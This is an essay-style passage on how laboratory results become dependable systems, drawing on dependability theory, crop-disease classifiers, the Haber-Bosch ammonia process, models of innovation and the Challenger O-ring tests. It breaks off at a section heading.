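# The role of engineering in turning laboratory research results into dependable real-world systems

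## What separates a research result from a dependable system?

Engineers, historians and sociologists of technology and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have asked how laboratory findings become systems that people can rely on. A laboratory result shows that something can work under conditions the experimenters chose, while a dependable system keeps working under other conditions, such as bad light, old equipment or users who have never met its makers. Engineers do much of the work of turning one into the other. Scholars and practitioners disagree about how far that work differs from research, and about whether it has to come before a system goes into use.

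### Findings, demonstrations and prototypes

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which sets out the definitions governments use to count research spending, describes research and development as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of it. Such work can produce a *research result*, a finding that researchers have established under conditions they chose and controlled. This control makes the finding more convincing. For example, if a team photographs every leaf against the same grey card, a difference between two photographs ought to come from the leaves.

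A *demonstration* shows that a system can do a task at least once, usually with its makers present. For NASA, a demonstration can be a one-time event in which highly qualified people, such as test pilots, take a system to the limits of its performance. Unlike a test, it does not involve gathering detailed data. A successful demonstration therefore does not show how an aircraft would behave with an ordinary pilot on its five-hundredth flight.

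NASA defines a *prototype* as a unit with the form, fit and function of the final product, built at a scale that represents the product operating in its real environment. Engineers use it to test the design thoroughly. A *breadboard*, in NASA's terms, shows function only. It is often built from whatever parts are available and gives no definitive information about performance in operation. A research group's "prototype" is often closer to a breadboard.

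*Hardening* is the engineering work of finding, removing and containing the ways a system fails in use. The vocabulary for these failures comes from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure occurs when the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Many errors never reach the user, and a fault can lie dormant until an input or a change in the surroundings activates it. Even careful laboratory staff will therefore miss a failure if their tests never activate the fault that causes it.

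### Dependability, reliability and safety

Avižienis and colleagues define *dependability* in two ways. Their original definition is the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", so a system that never fails still does not qualify if nobody has evidence that it can be trusted. Because real systems do fail, their alternative definition requires only that a system avoid failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". What is acceptable depends on the use. Daily errors are tolerable in a plant-identification game but not in an air traffic control system.

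Dependability covers five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is the continuity of that service over a stated period under stated conditions. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Integrity means that nothing alters the system improperly, and maintainability means that people can repair and modify it. Few systems need all five to the same degree, and some of them conflict.

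Reliability is judged only "under stated conditions." In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has studied accidents in computer-controlled systems for decades, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. By the same reasoning, a maker can call almost anything reliable if the stated conditions are narrow enough.

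Leveson also insists that reliability and safety are different properties, though people have long treated one as a measure of the other. A chemical plant that runs for years without interruption while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. A railway signal that breaks every week is unreliable and delays trains, but it fails safely if every fault turns it red. Safety also depends on the surroundings, which a count of breakdowns cannot measure. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall, where it is just as reliable but more dangerous.

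### A crop-disease classifier goes to the farm

Suppose a university team wants to diagnose crop diseases from photographs. The team picks thousands of leaves, photographs each one on a grey card and asks a plant pathologist to label it. The team then trains a classifier, a program that matches each image to a crop and disease from a fixed list. When tested on photographs held back from training, the classifier gets 99 in 100 right. Other groups repeat the test, get the same score and start improving the method. The result has reached *research readiness*, which means the evidence for it is good enough for others to build on.

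A ministry of agriculture now gives farmers the classifier in a phone app. One farmer photographs a whole plant at dusk, with soil, a weed and a thumb in the frame. The disease shows on the stem, and the team never collected examples of it. The classifier can answer only from its list, so it names a different disease, and the farmer buys the wrong spray. Nobody at the ministry finds out, because the app has no button for reporting a bad diagnosis and nobody has the job of reading reports. A new strain appears the next season, but the student who knew how to retrain the model has graduated.

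Nothing in the published result was false. The classifier had come to depend on single leaves and grey cards. This dependence was a dormant fault as long as every test photograph had both, and the farmer's picture activated it. But much of the trouble would have remained even if the classifier had scored higher on leaf photographs, because the ministry lacked *operational readiness*, the state in which a system, its operators and its support can do the real task and keep doing it. When NASA reviews a system for operational readiness, it examines hardware, software, personnel, procedures and user documentation. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, has a similar rule in *NAO 216-105B* (2016), its order on moving research into service. The order uses a nine-step scale related to the technology readiness levels that rate a technology's maturity. A project reaches the eighth step only when users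 have their training and documentation and an operator or user has approved the system.

The ministry and the farmer are fictional, but researchers have measured similar falls in accuracy. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained neural networks on 54,306 photographs from PlantVillage, a public collection that covers 14 crops and 26 diseases. Their best network named the right crop and condition for 99.35% of the photographs held back from training. Another network, which had scored almost as well on those photographs, got 31.4% right on 121 images from online sources such as agricultural advisory services, where guessing would give 2.6%. They acknowledged that their networks were limited to classifying single leaves, facing up, on a plain background. The 121 images were not farmers' own snapshots, but *Rethinking Plant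 Disease Diagnosis* (2025) describes the same problem with pictures that farmers submit to diagnostic services.

The controlled conditions also left clues to the disease class in the background of the photographs. In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) reduced each photograph to eight background pixels, four from the corners and four from the midpoints of the sides, which should carry no information about disease. A simple model given only those pixels picked the right class 49% of the time. The same procedure on a standard set of handwritten digits gave 11.7%, about the same as guessing. PlantVillage's photographers had used one camera and plain backgrounds, but something about how they took the pictures varied with the disease, so a classifier could raise its score by learning that variation instead of the symptoms.

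Newer models alone have not closed the gap between laboratory and field performance. In *AgriPath*, Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026) trained seven models on laboratory photographs, field photographs, or both, and scored each model separately on the two kinds. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that weights rare and common diseases equally.

| Training photographs | Score on laboratory photographs | Score on field photographs |
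|---|---|---|
| Laboratory only | 88.8–97.5 | 4.3–24.6 |
| Field only | 10.6–20.7 | 67.3–78.8 |
| Both | 92.0–97.2 | 68.7–78.4 |

In the middle row, models trained on field photographs did surprisingly badly on the tidy laboratory ones, so the difficulty of field photographs cannot fully explain the results. The match between training and use matters too. Some diseases in the collection appear mostly in one kind of photograph, so part of each collapse in performance may reflect diseases that a model had hardly seen. The largest model had seven billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026, so the table does not show how the strongest current models would perform.

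A real app, PlantVillage Nuru, reached farms by a different route. Its developers trained it to diagnose cassava, a staple root crop, using 2,756 leaf images from field sites in coastal Tanzania. In *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020) reported that Nuru scored 65%, compared with 40–58% for extension officers, the advisers who visit farms, and 18–31% for farmers. In the field, checking six leaves per plant instead of one raised Nuru's agreement with experts to 74–88%. The app works offline, offers Swahili, and follows its diagnosis with advice on what to do. A farmer would be better off with Nuru than with the invented classifier, despite the classifier's 99% score. Still, researchers picked the 50 plants for the field test and used a single model of phone, so even this trial was partly controlled.

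### The hardening argument

The case for putting engineering work between a result and its users has four premises.

1. Researchers establish a result under conditions they choose.
2. Use departs from those conditions in ways that cause failures.
3. Finding and fixing these failures is separate work that needs its own knowledge.
4. Failures in use cost more than failures that someone finds earlier.

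Therefore, engineers should harden a result before anyone uses it.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, given what "research result" means here. Its empirical part is the claim that the chosen conditions are narrower than those of use. Research conducted where the system will be used would count against that claim, for example a trial with the eventual users, on their own phones, over a whole season, with nobody selecting the plants. Nuru's developers took a step toward such research by collecting their images in fields.

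To weaken premise 2, a critic would need examples of systems that lost little performance between laboratory and field, ideally measured the same way in both. A model that could handle whatever photos farmers took, without any special preparation, would be a clear example. A critic could also question what the known failures prove. Noyan found the leak in the PlantVillage dataset without fieldwork, by analysing images that had been public for years. If more careful laboratory work would have caught the faults behind many failures in use, the remedy may be better research.

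Crop researchers disagree about premise 3, which would be weaker if existing methods could eliminate field failures. Mohanty and colleagues expected that more images, and more varied ones, would be enough for a substantial improvement. Noyan replied that new images can bring new biases. In one enlarged version of the collection, 31% of the classes had only field photographs and 48% had only laboratory ones, so a classifier could narrow down the disease by recognising the type of photograph. The figures from Mooraj and colleagues partly support both views. Adding field photographs to the training set raised field scores by 50 to 68 points but left them 14 to 27 points below the laboratory scores.

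The word "separate" in premise 3 would also be harder to defend if problems found in use led back to research. OECD's *Defining Experimental Development* (2019) classes operational trials of a new military air system as pre-production work, outside research. But when a trial reveals a problem that needs new experimental development, that work counts as "feedback R&D". If most serious problems were like this, hardening would look like more research. Failures that appear only when someone builds the system suggest instead that hardening is distinct from research. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop organised by Marie Farrell and colleagues, describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris. Its requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation until experiments on a physical testbed ran into the limits of the hardware.

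Premise 4 depends on the kind of failure. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when its harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude larger. Failures that do little harm and are quickly repaired would count against the premise, as would cases in which hardening a system cost more than the failures it prevented. A possible example of the latter, which they mention, is the Advanced Automation System, a replacement for the ageing US air traffic control computers. Its specification at first allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, a limit that a new contract in 1994 relaxed to five minutes, and the failed development wasted $1.5 billion. They also blame organisational incompetence, so the strict limit cannot fully explain the failure. Delay can also do harm. Farmers identify 18–31% of cassava problems unaided,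 so they lose out each season that an app able to identify 65% spends in further testing.

The conclusion also assumes that engineers can find the failures before use, which none of the four premises establishes. Some faults may not appear until thousands of farmers have used the app on their own plants. Requiring engineers to harden the app first would rule out the only way to find those faults.

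## Is technology simply applied science?

Premise 3 of the hardening argument holds that finding and fixing failures is separate work that needs its own knowledge. The opposing view is that technology is applied science: researchers produce the knowledge, and engineers use it. The laboratory chemistry behind ammonia synthesis did not cover most of the problems that engineers had to solve, even though the case looks like good evidence for the opposing view. Fritz Haber, a professor of physical chemistry, worked out in a university laboratory how to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. The German chemical company BASF then built a factory to do it, which took its engineers another four years.

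### Haber's bench apparatus

Until 1914 Chilean nitrate supplied two-thirds of the world's nitrogen fertiliser, according to Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*. Chemists hoped to replace it by taking nitrogen from the air and combining it with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction gives off heat and turns four volumes of gas into two, so low temperatures and high pressures favour ammonia. But it hardly proceeds at low temperatures, and heating the gases enough to speed it up also breaks ammonia back into its elements. A catalyst speeds up the reaction at a given temperature but cannot raise the yield above the equilibrium value, which depends only on the conditions. In 1900 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald offered BASF a process that used hot iron wire at atmospheric pressure. He claimed a yield of several per cent, which *The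 Haber-Bosch Heritage* (Appl, 1997) describes as far beyond equilibrium. Carl Bosch, a young chemist at BASF, found the flaw.

Haber measured the equilibrium first at atmospheric pressure and then, after his rival Walther Nernst disputed the figures, at higher pressures. He concluded that one pass over a catalyst would never convert enough of the gas. His apparatus therefore removed the ammonia and pumped the rest of the gas back over the catalyst. Early in 1909 he found that finely divided osmium, a very rare metal, gave 8% ammonia by volume at 175 bar and 600 °C.

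On 2 July 1909 Haber showed the apparatus to visitors from BASF. Johnson (2022), in *Making Ammonia*, recounts that trouble with a bolt delayed the start so long that Bosch went home. His colleague Alwin Mittasch and the company's chief mechanic stayed and eventually saw drops of liquid ammonia. In a letter quoted by Smil (1999), Haber told BASF's directors the next day that the apparatus had run for about five hours without interruption. (Appl puts the demonstration in April, but the letter and the Science Museum Group's *Sample of Haber's Synthetic Ammonia, 2 July 1909* support July.) The apparatus stood less than a metre high. Its designer, Haber's assistant Robert Le Rossignol, was present, as designers usually are at demonstrations.

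### Why hydrogen destroyed the steel

August Bernthsen, the head of BASF's laboratories, was horrified at the idea of working at 100 atmospheres because a vessel at only seven had just blown up. Bosch replied that he knew exactly what the steel industry could do and that the company should take the risk. The risk proved worth taking, but the steel failed almost immediately.

In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) described the first two production tubes. They were carbon steel, with walls about 30 mm thick, and gas burners heated them from outside. Bosch had put them in a reinforced concrete chamber away from the rest of the works. Each burst after running for 80 hours. He remarked that if the tubes had held osmium instead of BASF's new catalyst, the world's supply of the metal would have been lost, since the company had already bought it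 up.

Small laboratory converters had not had this problem because their outer walls stayed cool. In one of Haber's test vessels, packed insulation surrounded the hot catalyst, and ice water cooled the steel around it. Bosch's tubes had hot walls and ran for days instead of hours. The steel's weakness was a dormant fault that these new conditions activated.

Nitrogen was the first suspect, because chemists knew that it could form a brittle compound with iron. Chemical analysis of the burst tubes found none. Bosch then examined the metal's grain structure under a microscope, a method almost unknown in chemical engineering, which he knew only because he had started out as a metallurgist. Ordinary steel owes much of its strength to iron carbide. On the inside of the tubes the carbide-bearing crystals had disappeared, and fine cracks ran through what was left. Hydrogen had seeped into the hot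 metal and reacted with the carbide:

Fe₃C + 2H₂ → 3Fe + CH₄

The methane could not escape. It collected inside the steel under very high pressure and, together with the load on the tube, forced the grains apart. Further tests showed that hydrogen at high pressure and temperature always attacks carbon steel in this way. Careful temperature control only delayed the damage, and at the 400–450 °C that the catalysts needed, the delay was only hours or days.

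BASF's engineers looked for a metal that could protect the steel, but the candidates either broke down or let hydrogen through. A copper coil became completely permeable after 40 hours. Insulating the wall from inside did not work either, because compressed hydrogen filled the pores of the insulation and conducted heat through it. Bosch then realized that the same piece of metal did not have to both hold the pressure and keep the gas in.

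His converter of March 1911 had a thin lining of soft, low-carbon steel inside a thick jacket of strong carbon steel. The lining kept the gas in, except for some hydrogen that seeped through. Grooves on the lining's outer surface led this hydrogen to small holes drilled through the jacket, and it escaped into the air before it could build up pressure against the strong steel. The lining became brittle, but this hardly mattered because the gas pressed it so tightly against the jacket that it had no room to stretch and crack.

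Bosch had first thought that hydrogen and iron formed a brittle alloy, and only later work showed that methane caused the cracking. His design still worked because, under either explanation, the harm came from hydrogen at high pressure inside load-bearing steel, and the holes prevented that. An engineer could therefore make the converter dependable with a partly mistaken theory of why it broke, as long as he knew the conditions under which it broke.

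### The rest of the plant

The lined converter still failed because external heating weakened the jackets until they buckled, and a series of heavy explosions followed. Bosch's team moved the heat source inside, first by burning a little of the hydrogen in the converter, and used that method in production for more than ten years without an explosion in a converter. In larger converters, the reaction gave off enough heat to sustain itself, so the increase in scale that had exposed the first problem helped solve this one.

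Compressors were a different problem, because existing machines compressed air, and their users tolerated leaks and brief stoppages. Leaking hydrogen cost money and could explode, and a stoppage anywhere upset the whole plant for hours. The first compressors ran for no more than half a day. After years of work, BASF had 3,000-horsepower machines that ran for six months between cleanings. Its engineers also built their own recording instruments, including one that set off an alarm when traces of oxygen entered the gas. Bosch told his Nobel audience that whether the process was economical depended "entirely on smooth, continuous operation". Haber's five-hour run was too short to show whether the process could run that way.

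Osmium also had to be replaced, since a few kilograms could support only a small factory and it turned into a volatile oxide on contact with air. Mittasch's group set out to test almost every element as a substitute. They built small reactors with removable cartridges that held about two grams of catalyst, and kept 24 of the reactors running day and night. Appl counts more than 2,500 formulas tried in 6,500 runs by 1910. Bosch put the eventual number of tests at 20,000.

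The decisive clue came in November 1909, when a sample of magnetite, an iron ore, from one place in Sweden gave exceptionally good yields. Other magnetites were useless. Mittasch suspected that impurities in the Swedish ore were responsible, and began adding substances to iron to see what each did. By 1911 he had a cheap, active and long-lived catalyst made of iron with a few per cent of alumina and a little potassium. His group kept searching until 1922 and found only that adding some calcium helped. Johnson writes that the only way to find a suitable catalyst was to make and test each candidate. Chemists with much later instruments worked out most of the reasons this one succeeded. The alumina keeps the tiny iron crystals from fusing together, and the potassium makes it easier for nitrogen molecules to split on the iron's surface.

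The plant at Oppau, near BASF's main works, began production on 9 September 1913. According to Travis, it made 20 tons of ammonia a day at first and soon 30, a rate of about 11,000 tons a year. Every ammonia plant Appl knew of in 1997 still had the same basic layout.

### The linear model

In outline, the story still runs in one direction, from Haber's measurements through Bosch's converters to the works at Oppau. The *linear model of innovation* generalises that outline. In this model, innovation begins with basic research, moves to applied research and development, and ends with production and the spread of the product. Engineers do most of the development, but the model leaves out knowledge that originates with them because it assumes that the previous stage supplies everything they need.

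Many accounts trace the linear model to *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report that Vannevar Bush delivered to the US president in July 1945. Bush, an engineer who had directed American wartime research, wanted the government to keep funding science in peacetime. He called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress". In *Completing the Bush Model*, Stokes distinguishes this claim from another in the report, that basic research and practical aims do not mix, and says the pacemaker claim became the linear model. Bush also argued that a nation would recover in technology what it spent on science, which made his case attractive to government funders. But the full chain of stages is hard to find in Bush's text.

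The linear model has other origins. Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, found that writers had used and attacked the model for decades without documenting a source. He concluded that it grew in three steps: scientists linked basic research to applied research, business scholars added development, and economists added production and diffusion. In a second article called *The Linear Model of Innovation*, Godin (2011) showed that one early version dates from 1928, when Maurice Holland, who ran the engineering and industrial research division of the US National Research Council, described modern industries as the outcome of a "research cycle" of successive steps from basic research to sale. In the 1940s and 1950s the economist Rupert Maclaurin, who had helped one of the committees behind Bush's report, developed the version that later writers attacked.

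Godin also explained why the model survived criticism. Governments collect statistics on basic research, applied research, and development, so anyone describing innovation with official numbers has to start from those categories. It is easy to misread a table of spending by category as evidence that one category causes the next.

The historian David Edgerton doubted that anyone had ever believed in the linear model. In *"The Linear Model" Did Not Exist* (2004), he argued that critics had constructed it as a foil for their own, more sophisticated theories. Bush wrote about government support for basic research, a small part of all research, and did not offer a general theory of where innovations come from. Industrial companies, which spent most of their research money on development, had even less reason to think that all innovation came from academic science.

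Godin's history weakens Edgerton's claim only in part. Holland set out the stages in order, so at least one person held some kind of linear model. But a manager can believe that projects pass through stages without believing that basic research is the main source of new technology. Edgerton was targeting the second belief, which has a short list of committed supporters. The economist Nathan Rosenberg nevertheless announced in 1991 that "Everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead", in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022) reprints. Yet people keep reviving the model, and CSPO's *Science*, an essay from a science policy centre, expresses surprise that *Science: A New Golden Age*, a new report from the White House science office, invokes it again.

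The linear model can be tested, whether or not anyone believed it. If technology draws mainly on recent basic research, tracing technologies back to their sources should lead to that research. Two American agencies tried this in the 1960s and reached opposite conclusions.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The US Department of Defense paid for a large amount of research and wanted to know what it had gained. Its study, *Project Hindsight*, examined 20 weapon systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles and the C-141 transport aircraft. Teams of scientists and engineers analyzed each system, compared it with older equipment that did the same job, and looked for the advances that accounted for the improvement. They called each advance an "event", defined as work that produced significant new knowledge or showed that a new engineering idea could work. They searched back about 20 years,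 to the end of the Second World War.

Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson reported the outcome in *Science* in 1967. Of 710 events, 91% were technology and 9% were science. Nearly all the science had a practical purpose, usually a military one. Only two events, or 0.3%, came from research without a practical goal.

This was awkward for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which existed largely to fund such research. It commissioned a study from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (*TRACES*), which appeared in 1968. *TRACES* followed five innovations back 50 years or more: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas. It identified 341 important events. About 70% were "non-mission" research, done for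 the sake of knowledge. Another 20% were research with a practical mission, and the remaining 10% were development and application.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 weapon systems | 5 innovations, mostly civilian |
| Period searched | About 20 years | 50 years or more |
| Events found | 710 | 341 |
| Research without a practical goal | 0.3% | About 70% |

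Each study's findings suited its sponsor, but how far back each study searched can explain much of the disagreement, even if neither sponsor invented anything. TRACES found that about 90% of non-mission research was complete ten years before an innovation, and that such research was most frequent between 20 and 30 years before, so a study that looks back only 20 years misses the peak.

The TRACES figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose a technology has 100 events behind it, of which 70 are non-mission research. Only seven of those 70 fall in the last ten years. If all 30 of the other events fall in that period, a researcher who looks back ten years will find 37 events and classify seven of them, or 19%, as non-mission research, compared with 70% over the full history.

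It has not dropped to 0.3%, however, so the time window cannot be the whole explanation. The military chose weapons, whose makers had usually started from a military need. NSF's contractor chose five innovations, too few to represent technology in general, and at least two were instruments or methods that scientists wanted. Hindsight also counted only what was new in each system. Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged that the weapons they studied used older theories of physics throughout, and that counting each use would have far outnumbered the recent events.

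The history of ammonia synthesis is just as sensitive to the choice of starting date. An investigator who began in July 1909 would find metallurgy, compressors and thousands of catalyst tests, and would conclude that engineers had created the industry. One who went back to the 1870s would find the thermodynamics of Josiah Willard Gibbs, which made it possible to reason about chemical equilibrium. Both would be right about the events they found, but their counts would rest on the doubtful assumption that events are separate items of roughly equal weight. Credit cannot sensibly be divided between the theory and the engineering, because the industry needed both. Without equilibrium theory, BASF might have gone on testing processes like Ostwald's, and without the lined converter, Haber's result would have stayed in the laboratory.

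The two studies support the hardening argument better together than apart. They suggest that by the time engineers start building something, most of the undirected research it depends on is already old, so they can look it up. The new knowledge they need in the years just before use is mostly of another kind, and somebody has to produce it during the project.

### The chain-linked model

In *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), Stephen Kline, a mechanical engineer, and Nathan Rosenberg proposed replacing the linear model with a *chain-linked model*. Its central chain starts with a possible market rather than with research, and goes on to an invention or outline design, detailed design and testing, redesign and production, and finally distribution and sale. Research and the stock of existing knowledge lie alongside the whole chain, and people at any stage can turn to them.

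In Kline and Rosenberg's model, short feedback loops run from each stage of innovation to the one before, as when a test shows that a design is wrong. Longer loops run from users back to every earlier stage, including the original idea of what people need. Other paths connect the stages to knowledge. When designers meet a problem, they first look for an answer in what people already know. They ask for research only if they don't find one, and the results may take a long time to come back. The model also has a direct path from research to invention, for cases in which a discovery does start an innovation. In the other direction, industry supplies research with instruments, money and problems to work on.

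Most of these paths appear in the ammonia story. When the tubes burst, Bosch went back to the design, which is a short feedback loop. He looked first to existing knowledge and found a microscope technique from metallurgy that identified the damage. No material was known to resist hydrogen, so BASF began testing metals systematically. The project itself had started with Haber's discovery, which is the direct path that the linear model treats as the only one.

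Industry also supported the research, and Haber's laboratory result was itself partly a product of earlier engineering. Haber had signed contracts with BASF in March 1908, more than a year before the demonstration, and explained that he needed industry because state funds could not buy the apparatus and machines for his research. Johnson reports that Haber gained confidence in high pressures from two industrial techniques, including the liquefaction of air at 200 atmospheres. The osmium came through a maker of incandescent lamps.

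The chain-linked model is realistic because it has paths between nearly all of its parts, but those paths also let it fit almost any history, including one that runs straight from discovery to product, as the development of recombinant DNA into a biotechnology industry came fairly close to doing. The model therefore does not predict how much feedback a given project will need, or how much it will cost. Its more modest advantage over the linear model is that it helps managers expect redesign and leave time for it, whereas in the linear model every return to an earlier stage looks like a mistake.

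Kline and Rosenberg established that engineers send problems back to researchers as well as receiving answers. This does not settle the second half of premise 3, about knowledge, because an engineer might send back many problems and still have only the knowledge that scientists supplied.

### What propeller tests taught engineers

Walter Vincenti, who spent years in aeronautical research before turning to its history, argued in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) that engineers produce much of their own knowledge because they have to design things. An aircraft designer has to choose a propeller even without a theory of the phenomena involved, whereas a scientist who lacks a theory can work on another problem.

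One of his main cases is the propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford University between 1916 and 1926 for the US government's aeronautics committee. A propeller blade works like a wing moving in a circle, and theorists had tried to calculate its thrust by treating it as a row of small wing sections. At the time, this method was not accurate enough for design, because designers had poor data on wing sections and the theory did not properly account for how a propeller disturbs the air it is about to meet.

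Durand and Lesley avoided the problem by building and testing 48 model propellers, each three feet across. The models differed in a few features, such as the pitch, width and outline of their blades. Each model combined different values of these features, so that Durand and Lesley could see the effect of changing one while the others stayed constant. They tested every model in a wind tunnel over a range of conditions, measuring its thrust and the torque needed to turn it. Vincenti calls this method *parameter variation*, in which the experimenter measures how something performs while systematically changing the quantities that describe it or its operating conditions. Engineers had used it at least since John Smeaton's experiments on water wheels in the 1750s.

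Testing every size of propeller at every speed would have been hopeless. A little theory made it unnecessary. For propellers of one shape, as long as the stickiness and compressibility of the air have little effect, the thrust *T* follows

T = ρ n² D⁴ × f(V/nD)

where ρ is the density of the air, *n* the number of turns per second, *D* the diameter and *V* the forward speed of the aircraft. The function *f* is unknown, and nobody has to derive it. The equation shows only that it depends on the single ratio *V/nD*, so that an experimenter can measure it as one curve. A designer can then use the curve from a three-foot model to estimate the thrust of a nine-foot propeller of the same shape at quite different speeds.

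This equation comes from dimensional analysis, which uses only the units of the quantities involved. Engineers can use it to organise measurements and apply results from a model to a full-size propeller, but it does not explain why one blade is better than another. Durand and Lesley later compared their tunnel results with measurements from aircraft in flight. The two agreed well enough to be useful in design but not exactly, so designers also learned how far to trust the models.

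Vincenti accepted that scientists also vary parameters, but he thought engineers do it for a different purpose. Durand and Lesley wanted curves that propeller designers could use soon, not to test or develop a theory, and the method could supply these curves before any adequate theory existed. Mittasch searched for a catalyst in a similar way, although chemical additives cannot be ordered along a scale as blade widths can, and he had no equation to reduce the number of tests.

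From this and other cases in aviation, Vincenti sorted engineering knowledge into six categories. The ammonia plant supplies an example of each.

| Category | What it covers | Example from ammonia |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | How a device works and what arrangement it normally has | Circulating the gas and removing ammonia on each round |
| Criteria and specifications | Numerical targets that stand for a general aim | A compressor that runs six months without stopping |
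| Theoretical tools | Equations and concepts used in design | Calculating the equilibrium yield |
| Quantitative data | Measured values that a designer needs | How long a given steel resists hydrogen |
| Practical considerations | Lessons from making and running things | Where in a plant hydrogen damage tends to appear |
| Design instrumentalities | Ways of going about a design problem | Giving the two jobs of one wall to two parts |

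Science contributes most to the theoretical tools, a good deal to the data, and much less to the other rows. The right interval between stoppages, for example, depends on the price of hydrogen and the time that a plant needs to recover, and no law of chemistry implies that it should be six months. Vincenti's study of how aircraft came to have specified handling qualities gives a longer example. Pilots of the 1920s could say whether an aircraft felt right, but designers needed measurable quantities to work from. Research engineers and test pilots took about two decades to find quantities that matched what pilots felt, such as how hard the pilot has to pull on the stick for a given acceleration. Until then, scientists had no well-defined problem to solve.

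Calling all six categories applied science would make the claim that technology is applied science true only by redefining the term. The case for the broader label is that the people involved measured carefully, published their results and revised their ideas when the evidence went against them. Durand and Lesley's tests and BASF's experiments on steel do count as research under the OECD definition. But under the broader label, "applied science" would no longer mean applying what scientists already knew, and the claim would give no reason to expect that a good laboratory result contains most of what its users will need.

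### Knowledge that comes back

These cases partly support premise 3, because the knowledge that made ammonia production dependable was different from the knowledge that made it possible, and BASF could not have deduced the first from the second. They also count against it, because the work was not separate from research. Bosch's engineers ran controlled experiments, and Haber had already engineered the circulation of the gas and the recovery of its heat. The main difference between the two men was that Haber wanted to know whether the reaction could give a useful yield, while Bosch had to find out what would stop it from doing so month after month.

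Researchers may also have more work to do on a result after they hand it to engineers. BASF kept Haber's pressures and his circulating gas but replaced his catalyst and redesigned his converter. Some of what it learned led to new scientific research. The mixed catalyst was a new type of substance that chemists spent decades explaining, and hydrogen's attack on steel became a research subject itself. An organisation whose production department had no way to send problems back to its research department would have lost time on both.

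It is less certain how far this applies to other fields. Historians tend to choose cases in which the engineering was difficult, because easy transfers give them less to write about. Ammonia production and aircraft also had to be scaled up from models to full size, and that change of scale caused many of the failures. Those who call for an engineering discipline of AI rely on a similar claim that engineering has knowledge separate from science. But a trained model can go from the laboratory to its users as an exact copy, so any comparable gap would have to come from the conditions around the model.

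Even BASF kept learning after full-scale operation began. Bosch told an audience in 1932 that he knew from 20 years of experience that hydrogen could attack unprotected iron below 300 °C, and that it sooner or later caused breakdowns, often where engineers had not expected them. One of his photographs showed a fitting that had cracked in 1930. Later engineers plotted the temperatures and hydrogen pressures that different steels could withstand. Designers of ammonia plants came to choose alloys using this knowledge, some of which could only have come from plants already running.

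## Why does a result that holds in the laboratory fail in use?

Results from Haber's cool-walled laboratory vessel turned out to be poor evidence of how Bosch's hot-walled production tubes would behave. A trial is good evidence about another situation only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and the trial alone cannot show which ways those are.

### A test is a projection

The sociologist Trevor Pinch described testing a technology as a projection from test to use. An engineer sees a device work on a test stand, judges that the stand resembles the conditions of use, and concludes that the device will work in use too. No two situations are identical, so somebody has to decide which differences to ignore. Pinch and Harry Collins, who published *The Golem at Large* in 1998, thought the crucial question about a test was "how similar is the test to the actual use?" The passage is quoted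 in *The Naked Launch*, a page of course notes from UNC Charlotte.

Their example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its booster rockets against hot gas. Thiokol, the contractor, had based the joint on one in the Titan rocket, but the shuttle's booster was wider, with a longer joint and a pressure about a third higher. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, later tests and flights showed that the shuttle's joint bent more than Titan's. Engineers at Thiokol and NASA disagreed about how far the joint would open at lift-off.

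Each flight then served as a test for the next. Some boosters came back with eroded O-rings. The engineers knew about the damage but had reasons for tolerating it, and they kept classifying the joint as an acceptable risk. They had not agreed that the risk was acceptable in the cold. The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol engineers objected that the forecast temperature was too low for the rubber, but managers went ahead. The two groups disagreed partly about how much flights in warmer weather could show about a launch on a freezing morning.

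Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, later clamped a piece of the rubber and dipped it in a glass of ice water to show how cold stiffened it. This convinced much of the public. His demonstration also depended on judging that the clamped rubber was similar enough to the rubber in a booster joint, even if most people found that easy to judge.

Pinch's account explains why people can always dispute a test, but some judgements of similarity are still better than others. Engineers can test a disputed similarity, for example by chilling O-rings and timing how fast they spring back. This would settle the question of temperature, but not whether the other differences between the test and actual use matter.

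### Chickens and jet engines

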